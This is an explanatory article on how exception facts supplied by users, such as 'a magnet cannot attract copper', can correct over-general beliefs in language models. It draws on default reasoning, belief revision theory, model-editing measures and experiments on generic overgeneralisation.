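# Correcting over-general beliefs in language models with exception facts supplied by users

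## What is an over-general belief, and how can an exception correct it?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns general claims about the world from its training text, and some of those claims are too broad. An *over-general belief* is a claim about a category that the model applies even to members for which it is false. A user who notices the mistake can supply the missing exception, and experiments can test whether the model's other answers then improve.

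*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) gives a simple example. Its question-answering system concludes that a magnet can pick up a penny because it believes that metals are magnetic. The user objects that not all metals are magnetic, and gives copper as an exception.

A longer dialogue in the same paper shows that finding the right correction can take more than one attempt. The system first explains that a penny consists of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is copper. The system accepts this but still concludes that the magnet attracts the penny, this time from the premise that magnets attract copper. The answer changes only when the user rejects that premise too. The user's first reply was true but did not help, because the error lay in the system's general claim about metals, which it then applied to copper.

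The sentence that worked, "a magnet cannot attract copper", is an *exception fact*, which states that a member or subtype of a category lacks a property that the general claim gives to the category. It also helped when the user later asked about a copper pan. With the correction in its input, the system answered that a magnet cannot attract the pan.

### What counts as a belief

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues use a deliberately simple definition of belief, in which a model believes X if it answers "yes" to "Is X true?" Before their system offers an explanation, it asks the model whether each premise is true, and it discards the explanation unless the model answers "yes" each time.

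The definition is easy to apply, but it treats the reply to one question, in one wording, as the whole belief. A model might agree that metals are magnetic and then deny that a magnet will pick up every piece of metal, and the definition gives no way to decide which answer counts. It also leaves out how the model uses the claim elsewhere, such as when it drafts a plan for a scrapyard and proposes a magnet to lift out the aluminium cans.

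Early models did have this problem. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested models that are tiny by present standards, with about 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights). The models scored under 70% for consistency across rewordings of the same claim, and their results on claims that follow from one another were mixed.

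Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for a good deal more than a "yes". They look for belief in the internal state of the network, and they set four requirements for calling such a state belief-like:

- accuracy: it should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer
- coherence: it should not contradict itself, and it should stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning ("the cup is to the right of the dog", "the dog is to the left of the cup")
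- uniformity: it should take the same form whatever the subject
- use: it should actually guide what the model writes

All four come in degrees, so on this account a model can partly believe that metals are magnetic, meaning that the claim influences some of its answers but not others.

Something similar turned up in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims in the model, then tested whether it used a claim in related tasks, whether it held on to the claim under challenge, and whether its internal states resembled those for true statements. One version of the model had trained on documents that described gravity as following an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). It used the false law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when the researchers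 asked it to criticise a text that stated it. By the simple definition, whether the model believed the law depends on which question one asks.

This worry is smaller for the strongest current models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) put 16 differently framed questions to each of nine models about 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. It tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-back answers. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions put those answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. In the best models, one plain request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers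 combined. None of the cases involved a category and its exceptions, so the result applies to over-general beliefs only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a direct question is a fair measure of belief in a strong 2026 model but a poor one in the small or old models used in many of the experiments with exceptions.

A measure of how strongly a model supports a claim doesn't show how easily the model would give it up. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The claim about Oslo is more fragile. The paper's measure takes the other statements that the model accepts or leaves open, adds each in turn as a condition, and counts how often the model still supports the original claim. It was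 applied to 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, each on three subjects. Among claims with equal support, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated objections in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. Two models could therefore agree equally firmly that metals are magnetic, yet one might drop the claim at the user's first objection while the other kept it.

### Generics and universal claims

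"Metals are magnetic" is a *generic*, a generalisation without a quantifier such as "all". A generic can be true despite exceptions. A *universal claim* is a generalisation with "all", so a single exception makes it false. For example, one albino raven refutes "all ravens are black" but not "ravens are black".

A generic is not just a loose way of saying "most", as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* show. "Books are paperbacks" is false although most books are paperbacks, and people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred carries it. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them, while "ducks are female" is false although every duck that lays eggs is female.

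"Metals are magnetic", in the everyday sense that a magnet picks them up, is false as a universal claim and almost certainly false as a generic too. Magnets attract iron, nickel, cobalt and many of their alloys, but hardly any other common metal. Even if most metals were magnetic, that would not be enough to make the generic true, just as "books are paperbacks" sounds false although most books are. Some generics are true when only a small minority has the property, such as "ticks carry Lyme disease". But Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Penguins Don't Fly*, following earlier work in linguistics and philosophy, note that these uncommon properties are often dangerous. Sticking to a magnet is not very dangerous, so "metals are magnetic" is probably not a generic of this kind.

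### How a general claim reaches a particular case

Inferring that a subtype has the properties of its category is called *property inheritance*. For example, vertebrates have brains and vipers are vertebrates, so vipers have brains. The answer about the penny uses the same reasoning with one more step. The penny is copper, copper is a metal, and metals are magnetic, so the magnet attracts the penny. The only false premise is that metals are magnetic.

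Property inheritance can also go wrong when the general claim is sound. Allaway and colleagues give the standard example: penguins are birds, birds can fly, so penguins can fly. They point out that databases of common-sense knowledge contain many generics but rarely list the exceptions, so any program that reasons from these databases is prone to this mistake.

People avoid over-general conclusions by *default reasoning*, also called defeasible or nonmonotonic reasoning. They draw a conclusion from a general rule and withdraw it when they learn of an exception. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that she flies, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that she is a penguin.

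In classical logic, an exception cannot correct a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. If the rule is "all birds fly", a bird that does not fly therefore produces a contradiction, from which anything follows. Logicians have built many systems to avoid this problem. In the one Raymond Reiter published in 1980, the rule becomes "if something is a bird, and nothing known rules out its flying, conclude that it flies". Suppose we know only that Tweety and Chilly are birds and that Chilly does not fly. We can then conclude that Tweety flies, while the rule does not apply to Chilly and needs no change.

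A language model contains no explicit rule of this kind that a user could inspect. The logic describes how a model should answer after a correction, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### A false rule, or a good rule in the wrong place

"A magnet cannot attract copper" and "penguins cannot fly" call for different repairs, although they look like the same sort of correction. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) distinguishes three ways a case can conflict with a generalisation. The case may be a counter-example, which shows that the generalisation is false, as when someone claims that the school can be reached only by bus or train and Bob arrives by car. It may be an error, where the information about the case is faulty, as when a clerk has registered a student under the wrong number. Or it may be a true exception, where both statements are correct, as when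 students have no salary but Eve is a PhD student with a bursary.

In these terms the penguin is an exception and copper is a counter-example. The term "exception fact" covers a user's correction in either case. "Birds fly" is worth keeping, and a model that wrongly applies it to penguins needs only the exception. "Metals are magnetic" should be replaced, because a model that only adds "except copper" will still give wrong answers about aluminium, silver, gold and lead. The model needs the rule that magnets attract iron, nickel, cobalt and many of their alloys. The more general objection that "not all metals are magnetic" does not supply this rule, since it leaves open which metals are.

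The two repairs are less distinct than they may seem. Sacco and colleagues describe a generalisation that tolerates exceptions as a universal claim with the exceptional cases removed. For example, "prime numbers are odd" becomes true once the number 2 is excluded. "Metals are magnetic" could also be made true by excluding copper, aluminium, silver and every other non-magnetic metal, but the result would be nearly useless because the list of exceptions would include most metals. The list for "birds fly" is shorter but hard to complete, since it includes newly hatched birds and birds with broken wings as well as penguins, ostriches and emus.

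So the exception fact alone is not enough to determine which repair the user wants. Choosing the repair also requires knowledge about the rest of the category, which the model either already has or must get from further corrections.

### Three routes for a correction

The simplest way to supply an exception is to put it in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. If the user writes "a magnet cannot attract copper", the model can use that sentence while it remains in the prompt, but a new conversation starts without it.

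With a stored memory, a program outside the model saves the user's correction. When a new question arrives, the program searches its saved corrections and adds any that look relevant to the prompt. TeachMe, the system that got the penny wrong, works this way, and its model never changes.

The remaining option is to change the model itself. *Model editing*, also called knowledge editing, changes a model's answers about chosen facts without fully retraining it, usually by adjusting some of its weights. After a successful edit, the model gives the new answer without a reminder in the prompt.

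Researchers saw early on that supplying a fact as text and editing it into a model's weights both have drawbacks. Hase and colleagues observed that a fact placed in the input doesn't change the weights, so it has no effect on questions asked without it. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues objected that, as of 2022, researchers had shown weight editing to work only in limited settings, such as correcting a single error, and that it could cause changes far beyond the intended fact.

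### Three things to measure

Three measures describe the result of a correction made by any of these routes. *Edit success* is whether the model now gives the new answer to the question the user corrected. *Propagation* is whether answers that follow from the correction also change. Its weakest form is giving the new answer to a reworded version of the same question. *Locality* is whether answers that do not depend on the correction stay the same.

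Hase and colleagues illustrate the three with a viper. If the correction is "a viper is a vertebrate", the model should also come to believe that "vipers are vertebrates" and "a viper has a brain". Its answers on whether vipers are venomous and whether Chile is a country should not change. The venom question is the harder test of locality because it concerns the same animal but is logically independent of the correction. The copper example yields a similar set of questions.

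| Question after the correction | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Can a magnet attract copper? | No | Edit success |
| Does copper stick to magnets? | No | Propagation, by rewording |
| Can a magnet pick up a copper pan? | No | Propagation, by consequence |
| Can a magnet pick up an iron nail? | Yes | Locality, close to the correction |
| Does copper conduct electricity? | Yes | Locality, same metal |
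| Is Chile a country? | Yes | Locality, unrelated |

None of these measures is very useful without the others. A model that has only memorised the corrected sentence passes the edit success test and all the locality tests, but still predicts that a magnet will attract a copper pan, so it fails on propagation. A model that now answers "no" to every question about magnets does well on edit success and propagation, but fails the locality test that asks whether a magnet attracts an iron nail.

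It is harder to say how a correction about copper should affect the model's answer about an aluminium can. A model that believed metals are magnetic would have said that a magnet picks up the can. A fact about copper doesn't imply anything about aluminium, so the model would pass a strict test of locality if it kept giving that wrong answer, but a user who wanted to remove the general belief would consider this a failure.

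## Which answers should change after an exception is supplied?

Judging a correction requires first deciding which of the model's other answers should change. The aluminium can example shows that this is not always obvious. The table below contains a fuller set of questions. The model starts out believing that metals are magnetic, so it answers "yes" to every question. The user then tells it that a magnet cannot attract copper.

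| Question | What should happen to the "yes" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can a magnet pick up a copper pan? | Change to "no" | The pan is copper |
| Can a magnet pick up a copper wire? | Change to "no" | The wire is copper too, and its shape makes no difference |
| Can a magnet pick up aluminium foil? | Undecided by the new fact | Aluminium is not copper, but the rule behind the "yes" has lost support |
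| Can a magnet pick up an iron nail? | Stay | The model has separate knowledge that magnets attract iron |
| Can a magnet pick up a nickel bar? | Stay | Same reason, provided the model knows about nickel |
| Are all metals magnetic? | Change to "no" | One exception refutes a universal claim |
| Are metals magnetic? | Undecided by the new fact | A generic can be true despite exceptions |

The sentence about copper mentions neither iron nor aluminium, so logic alone gives no reason to treat the nail and the foil differently. But the model's training text contains many examples of magnets sticking to iron, which would still support the answer about the nail if the model dropped its general claim about metals. A model that had only inferred that answer from the general claim should become less confident about the nail as well as the foil. The "stay" rows are therefore right only for a model that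 learned those answers separately from the general claim, and a careful tester would check that first.

One answer to an "undecided" question can still be better than the other. A model that changes its answer to "no" on both questions has improved, but the fact about copper is not enough to justify the change.

### Specific information overrides general information

The rows about the pan and the wire follow from the *Penguin Principle*, a rule of default reasoning. When a statement about a category conflicts with one about a subtype of that category, the one about the subtype takes precedence. Lascarides and Asher (1991), in *Discourse Relations and Defeasible Knowledge*, illustrate the rule with Tweety the penguin, who doesn't fly although birds do.

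They studied how readers work out the order of events in a story. In "Max stood up. John greeted him", readers assume that the events happened in the order of the sentences. In "Max fell. John pushed him", they assume the push came first. The more specific rule about pushes and falls overrides the general rule about stories, just as the rule about penguins overrides the one about birds.

For the copper pan, "metals are magnetic" and "a magnet cannot attract copper" imply opposite answers. Copper is a kind of metal, so the statement about copper is more specific and takes precedence. The same rule covers exceptions to exceptions. Some copper pans have a layer of magnetic steel in the base so that they work on induction hobs, and a magnet sticks to those. A user who adds this fact should get a "yes" for such pans and a "no" for other copper pans.

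The principle only helps when one category lies inside the other. Lascarides and Asher contrast it with a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, nothing follows about Nixon, because neither group is a subtype of the other. Alloys cause the same trouble for magnets. The American five-cent coin is three quarters copper and one quarter nickel. A rule about copper suggests that a magnet will not pick it up, a rule about nickel suggests that it will, and neither rule is more specific. (It doesn't, but one has to know about the alloy to say so.)

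The principle does not settle the question about aluminium foil either. The user has supplied no information about aluminium, so nothing overrides the general claim, and a reasoner who applied the default mechanically would still say "yes". *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) allows for new information that weakens a conclusion without overturning it. The roughly 95,000 questions in its dataset are about whether new information strengthens a conclusion, weakens it or leaves it unchanged. In one example, cats sleep in trees and a "Wumox", an invented animal, is a cat, so Wumoxes presumably sleep in trees. The fact that cheetahs are cats that do not sleep in trees only weakens this conclusion. If the Wumox is a kind of cheetah, the same fact contradicts it. The fact that dogs do not sleep in trees has no effect, because dogs are not cats.

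Carried over to magnets, the fact about copper should make a model less confident about aluminium foil, while "a magnet cannot attract wood" should make no difference to it. The researchers based their labels on linguistic theory and on studies of how people judge such arguments, so the labels have some basis beyond intuition. They give only the direction of the change, though, and not its size. (The 12 models that Allaway and McKeown tested followed these patterns unevenly.)

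### Giving up as few beliefs as possible

If the model believes the universal claim "all metals are magnetic", the exception contradicts it, and the model must give up some old belief. Belief revision theory, a field on the border of logic and computer science, studies which beliefs to give up in such cases. Its dominant framework, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who wrote *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

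The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains how it works. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from them, and it defines three ways to change the set:

- *expansion* adds a sentence and removes nothing
- *contraction* removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what remains
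- *revision* adds a sentence and keeps the set consistent, by first removing the opposite of that sentence and then adding it

No real reasoner draws every consequence of its beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read AGM's belief set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it. On this reading, a model that accepts the copper correction is committed to answering "no" for the copper pan, even if nobody has asked about pans yet. AGM could therefore serve as a standard for which other answers should change after a correction.

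The guiding idea of AGM is to give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. Suppose a model believes that all metals are magnetic and that copper is a metal. Together these imply that copper is magnetic, which the user denies. Dropping either belief is enough to fix this, so dropping both would seem unnecessary. The AGM procedure is to find the largest sets of old beliefs that don't imply the rejected sentence, select the best of them, and keep the beliefs that all the selected sets share. If dropping either belief looks equally good, the model suspends judgement on both.

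To avoid that, the model needs a ranking of its beliefs. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, which usually means keeping laws of nature and giving up single facts. Applied crudely to copper, this rule would wrongly keep the law that all metals are magnetic and conclude that copper is not a metal. A sensible ranking would put "copper is a metal" higher, because it also explains a great deal, such as why copper conducts electricity and bends without shattering. But AGM takes the ranking as given and can't correct a bad one.

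After giving up a general belief because of an exception, a user still has to decide how much of it to keep. *Belief revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) gives the example of a database that contains four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. If the bird turns out to be black and the user gives up the rule about swans, they could still keep a weaker rule. It could say that all European swans except the bird in the trap are white, or that all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white, and logic doesn't determine which to choose.

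The copper case has a similar fallback, "all metals except copper are magnetic". It follows from the old belief and fits the new fact, so keeping it helps minimise the loss of old beliefs. The formal rules of AGM also allow the model to discard it if the model ranks other beliefs higher. However, judging corrections by how many old beliefs they keep favours a model that still says a magnet picks up aluminium foil. This standard works well when most of the old beliefs are true, but many consequences of an over-general belief are false.

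AGM also covers undoing a correction. Suppose the user says, "Sorry, I was wrong, a magnet does attract copper." Under a requirement called Recovery, the most disputed part of the theory, putting the removed belief back restores everything lost with it, so the model would again believe that all metals are magnetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then reports that Cleopatra did have a child, the reader still has no reason to believe that she had both a son and a daughter. Similarly, a model that has come to doubt the whole rule about metals need not return to it just because one metal turns out to be magnetic after all.

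### An exact test of scope

The *scope* of an exception is the set of cases to which it should apply. The dataset paper *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026; current version October 2026) describes a way to check scope by computer. A language model receives a small theory and proposes a repair. A separate program then works out everything the theory predicts before and after the repair.

The theories contain four kinds of statement. In terms of birds, they are:

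- facts, such as "Tweety is a penguin"
- strict rules, which have no exceptions, such as "penguins are birds"
- defaults, which hold unless something blocks them, such as "birds fly"
- defeaters, which block a default without proving the opposite, such as "if something is a penguin, do not conclude that it flies"

A theory can also include priorities, which settle which rule wins when two of them conflict.

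The paper's toy example has four birds, two of them penguins, and a theory that predicts that all four fly. Someone then observes that one of the penguins does not fly. An exception for that penguin alone removes the mistake about it but leaves the same mistake about the other penguin. An exception for all birds removes both mistakes but also withdraws the correct predictions about the other two birds. An exception for penguins withdraws only the two wrong predictions.

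Cooper and colleagues turn this into an equation. Let E(D⁻) be everything the theory predicts before the repair, E(Dₕ) everything it predicts afterwards, and W the set of predictions that the repair should withdraw. A permitted repair passes if

E(D⁻) ∖ E(Dₕ) = W

The left side of the equation is the set of predictions that have disappeared. The repair fails if any prediction in W survives or any prediction outside W is lost. Any repair that satisfies the equation gets full credit, so the model does not have to match a reference answer.

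For copper, W would contain the predictions that a magnet attracts the pan and the wire. An exception for the pan alone fails because it leaves the prediction about the wire unchanged. An exception for all metals fails because it also removes the correct predictions about the iron nail and the nickel bar. An exception for copper passes. The equation doesn't allow for "undecided", so the test's designer has to put the prediction about the aluminium foil either inside W or outside it. Putting it outside gives the test the same flaw as a strict test of locality.

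The standard is also weaker than a user's in one respect. A defeater withdraws the prediction that a magnet attracts the pan, but the theory may then predict nothing about the pan. The answer "I don't know" would therefore pass the test, but it would not satisfy a user who said that a magnet *cannot* attract copper.

Cooper and colleagues built their released tasks from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes and their products do. They evaluated models on 336 tasks, of which 150 require the model to supply a missing fact, 150 require it to supply a missing rule, and 36 require it to revise a theory by adding an exception. Simple symbolic repairs solved all 336 without a language model.

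That result exposed a weakness in the revision tasks. In each task, W contains only the prediction that the observation contradicts, so an exception as narrow as exempting a single penguin is enough to pass. Under the same rules, the sensible exception for all penguins would fail in the toy example, because it would also withdraw the prediction about the second penguin.

High scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model can choose a sensible scope. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every task under two prompt styles. The other four models failed 1,054 times in total, almost always because the answer was in the wrong format or ran past the length limit. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all 336 tasks with one prompt style but only 133 with the other, and all its failures were format errors. Only 36 of the 1,054 failures were well-formed answers that missed their target,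 and no well-formed revision removed a prediction that should have stayed.

The checking program catches exceptions that are too broad. The researchers deliberately wrote an over-broad exception and applied it to all 36 revision tasks. The exception always removed the contradicted prediction, but in 34 tasks it also removed protected predictions, and the program rejected it in all 34.

Cooper and colleagues have designed a proper test of scope but have not yet run it. Each task will describe several entities, and the model will have to work out which of them should share the exception. The exceptions will come from biological constraints on which groups of species can have a given gene function. A symbolic search must solve every task before any model attempts it, so that a failure can't be due to an impossible task. The researchers then plan to test whether models learn to choose the right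 scope from examples of correct repairs, and whether telling them the consequences of their first attempt helps.

### How much can one fact settle?

In the toy example, the right scope is known only because the researchers stipulated it. They point out that one flightless penguin would not establish that penguins in general are the exception. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difficulty affects the whole idea of editing a model's beliefs, because a single new fact often does not determine what else should change.

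One reason it is hard to decide which answers should change is that a new fact can fit many possible worlds. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and it is unclear what probability a model should give to each. This problem is especially common with denials. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister might live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one of them.

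The right response also depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple seems to count as evidence that ravens are black, which sounds absurd. If every raven seen so far is black and only one object in the world remains unseen, finding that it is a green apple makes the claim certain. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence. Two people with different beliefs about how much remains unseen can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. The same goes for a model, so a tester who doesn't know its background beliefs can't tell whether it has responded well. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had taken those beliefs into account.

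Even experts may not be able to supply the right answers. Suppose biologists discover a new species and a model learns that it is a vertebrate. This should change the model's estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. In the similar viper example from 2021, "a viper is a vertebrate" was supposed to leave the answer about venom unchanged. The two cases are compatible because we already know that vipers are venomous, but we don't know whether the new species is. The iron nail and the aluminium foil differ in the same way.

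To obtain exact answers, Hase and colleagues generated an artificial dataset of simple sentences about entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The dataset contained 204 million tokens (words or parts of words). Some properties made others more likely; for example, a person's place of education affected their probable occupation. The researchers trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. A Bayesian model updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence arrives, so the researchers could use it to calculate the exact probability that an ideal reasoner would give to each related claim after an edit.

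One test changed where a person named Grace Stone Coates had studied. According to the Bayesian model, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new place of education but did not change the occupation. Across edits that should have changed a second answer about the same subject, it answered the edited question correctly every time but the second question correctly just 1% of the time. Its answers about other subjects hardly changed.

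The 1% is a poor guide to current systems because the model was tiny, the researchers tried only one editing method, and the model had not properly learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean even before the edits. Hase and colleagues allow that a larger model might do better. For setting standards, it matters more that an exact answer existed, which was possible because the researchers had fixed how the properties in their world depend on one another.

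Nobody has specified which answers should change in the copper example. "A magnet cannot attract copper" contradicts something the model believed, but it is consistent with several possibilities. Copper might be the only non-magnetic metal. Copper, silver and gold, which are chemically similar, might be the only exceptions. Or only a few metals, such as iron, nickel and cobalt, might be magnetic. A magnet would pick up aluminium foil in the first two cases but not in the third.

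How much an exception should change a model's other answers depends on its background beliefs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model considers two hypotheses, that 95% of metals are magnetic or that only 10% are, and that under either hypothesis, learning about one metal gives no information about another. If the model starts out 90% confident in the first hypothesis, it should put the probability that aluminium is magnetic at about 87%. A user then tells it that another metal is not magnetic. This is 18 times as likely under the second hypothesis (90% against 5%), so the model's confidence in the first should fall to one third, and its probability for aluminium to 38%. For a model that starts out 99% confident, the probability for aluminium falls only from 94% to 82%. Both models have updated correctly, but the first should now answer that aluminium is probably not magnetic,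 and the second that it probably is.

The argument holds for aluminium because the fact about copper does not determine the answer. It is much weaker for the rest of the table. No plausible background belief would justify keeping the original answer about the copper wire or the claim that "all metals are magnetic", and a model with good separate evidence about iron should keep its answer about the nail under either hypothesis.

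Even for aluminium, the problem is smaller than it is for many edits in the research literature. Hase and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations of model editing change true answers into false ones, such as moving the Space Needle from Seattle to London, so testers can't check the facts to see what else would be different. The copper correction is true, and a magnet does not in fact pick up aluminium foil, so a tester can mark the answer about foil against the facts. But the mark no longer measures only what the model inferred from the correction. A model might answer "no" because the correction changed its general claim about metals, or because the question triggered recall of something about aluminium in its training data. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to know how corrections spread, but probably not to a user who only wants right answers.

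The user can also remove much of the uncertainty. Hase and colleagues complain that the usual edit is a bare sentence, with no source, evidence or conversation to help interpret it. A person who hears "a magnet cannot attract copper" would often know from the conversation whether the speaker meant only copper or metals in general. If the user instead writes that "a magnet cannot attract copper or most other metals", a model should at least stop assuming that the magnet will pick up the foil.

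## Do language models hold over-general beliefs?

How far a correction should spread depends on what the model believed beforehand, so it matters how often models hold over-general beliefs. A model might accept a false generic, such as "metals are magnetic", or it might take a true one, such as "birds fly", to mean "all birds fly". Most of the experiments concern the second error, which psychologists had already found in people.

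### People also accept "all ducks lay eggs"

The generic "ducks lay eggs" is true, but the universal claim "all ducks lay eggs" is false. In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) asked 56 adults to answer "yes" or "no" to generic and universal claims. Participants accepted universal claims like the one about ducks 51% of the time, and claims such as "all tigers have stripes", which fail only for unusual animals such as albinos, 78% of the time. The researchers named this the *generic overgeneralisation effect*, in which people who accept a generic tend to accept the corresponding universal claim too, even though it is false.

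The effect appeared only for properties that seem to belong to the nature of the category. Participants accepted claims about other properties, such as "all cars have radios" and "all pit bulls maul children," 13 to 14% of the time.

Some participants might have taken "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck, or all female ducks. To discourage these readings, the researchers told another 27 people how many ducks there are in the world (431 million, an invented figure) before asking the question. Acceptance of this type of claim fell to 30%. Ignorance of the exceptions does not fully explain the remaining acceptance, because in a further experiment, people who had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs still accepted "all ducks lay eggs" on almost 20% of trials (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024, *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*).

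Leslie and colleagues think generics express the mind's default way of generalising. Checking whether a claim holds for every member of a category takes more effort, so people sometimes judge the generic claim instead. Language models learn from text people wrote, so they might pick up the same habit.

### Do models say "all"?

In *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ralethe and Buys (2022) looked for the effect in BERT and RoBERTa, two small models from 2018 and 2019 that predict missing words. They collected about 14,600 generics about animals and put a blank in front of each one, as in "___ lions have manes". They checked how highly the models ranked six quantifiers: "all", "every", "most", "many", "some" and "few". BERT's top five guesses for the lion sentence were on this list, with "all" first.

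Their main score, the mean reciprocal rank, averages values of 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. The models scored between 0.33 and 0.43. Ralethe and Buys then trained them further on about 400,000 facts about animals and descriptions of each animal, to try to make exceptions more prominent. The scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.15. They took this to mean that the facts had reduced overgeneralisation without eliminating it.

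This is weak evidence for two reasons. First, as Allaway and colleagues point out, "some ducks lay eggs" is true, so a model that fills the blank with "some" has not overgeneralised. Second, the extra training may only have made the models predict quantifiers less often. After that training, BERT's top guesses for the sentence about lions having manes were "mountain", "young" and "male". Male lions do have manes, but mountain lions don't. In "___ lions are animals", where "all" would be correct, both models ranked "all" below words such as "mountain" and "female".

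Allaway and colleagues asked four models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters) for the five best quantifiers to put in front of each of 10,488 generics about animals, and counted how often the models suggested "all" or "every". They repeated the test with an exception in the prompt, such as "Birds can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. Therefore, ___ birds can fly." The exception made GPT-4 much less likely to suggest "all" or "every", but it made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more likely to do so. Asking for five suggestions probably inflates the effect, because a model that has already suggested "most", "many" and "some" may add "all" to complete the list.

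A second test was closer to the one with people. For 1,000 generics, the researchers asked in separate prompts whether the universal claim was true ("all birds can fly") and whether the exception was true ("penguins cannot fly"). GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rejected the universal claim and accepted the exception for 71% of the generics. For most of the rest they accepted both, which is a contradiction. They accepted the universal claim while denying the exception for only about 2% of generics, so ignorance of the exceptions explains little of the effect. Like the people who had just been thinking about male ducks, these models had the relevant fact but did not always use it. (Llama 2 often rejected both statements or gave no clear answer, so its results mean little.)

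### Does a new subtype inherit the property?

Allaway and colleagues also tested property inheritance, using invented animals so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. In one prompt, they stated that sheep have horns and that a "Yeb" is a sheep, then asked whether it logically follows that a Yeb has horns. In another version, they added the exception that sheep whose horns have been removed for safety do not have horns. The table shows the share of "yes" answers.

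| Model | Without the exception | With the exception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 72.7% |

In strict logic the answer should always be "no", because "sheep have horns" allows for hornless sheep. The high figures in the middle column therefore suggest that the models treated the generic as a universal claim, as Kirkpatrick and Sterken also found in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

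Under default reasoning, though, "a Yeb has horns" is a sensible conclusion, and the exception doesn't undermine it, since nothing suggests that this Yeb lost its horns. GPT-4 usually kept the conclusion, while GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped it and often drew the opposite one. When the researchers asked whether it follows that a Yeb does *not* have horns, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "yes" 58% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-4. The same model could thus apply either a rule or an exception too widely, depending on whether it saw an exception.

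### Robins, penguins and a distraction

The prompt about the Yeb states the rule about sheep, so a model doesn't need to know anything about sheep to answer. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested what models already knew. Its dataset consists of *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model passes if it gives a higher probability to "can fly" after "a robin" than after "a penguin". A model guessing at random would pass half the time.

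The dataset has 49,280 pairs covering 3,645 properties. The 22 models, the largest being the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, passed 68% of the time on average. They did well when the two things had little in common, such as a bear and a bottle for "can breathe". They did much worse when the two things were similar, such as a walrus and a shark for "is a mammal". GPT-J had the best result on similar pairs, at only 76%.

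Models that extend properties too readily to neighbouring categories would produce this pattern. But the test only compares two probabilities. A model fails if it assigns a slightly higher probability to penguins flying than to robins flying, even if both probabilities are low, so a failure doesn't prove that the model believes penguins fly.

Misra and colleagues then tested the models with an invented subtype. To pass, a model had to prefer "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" to the same sentences with "penguin" in place of "robin". On animals, the models passed 69% of the time, slightly more than the 67% on the plain sentences. Some of these passes were probably luck or word association, since a model that had wrongly favoured the penguin in the plain sentences still passed the matching wug test 41% of the time.

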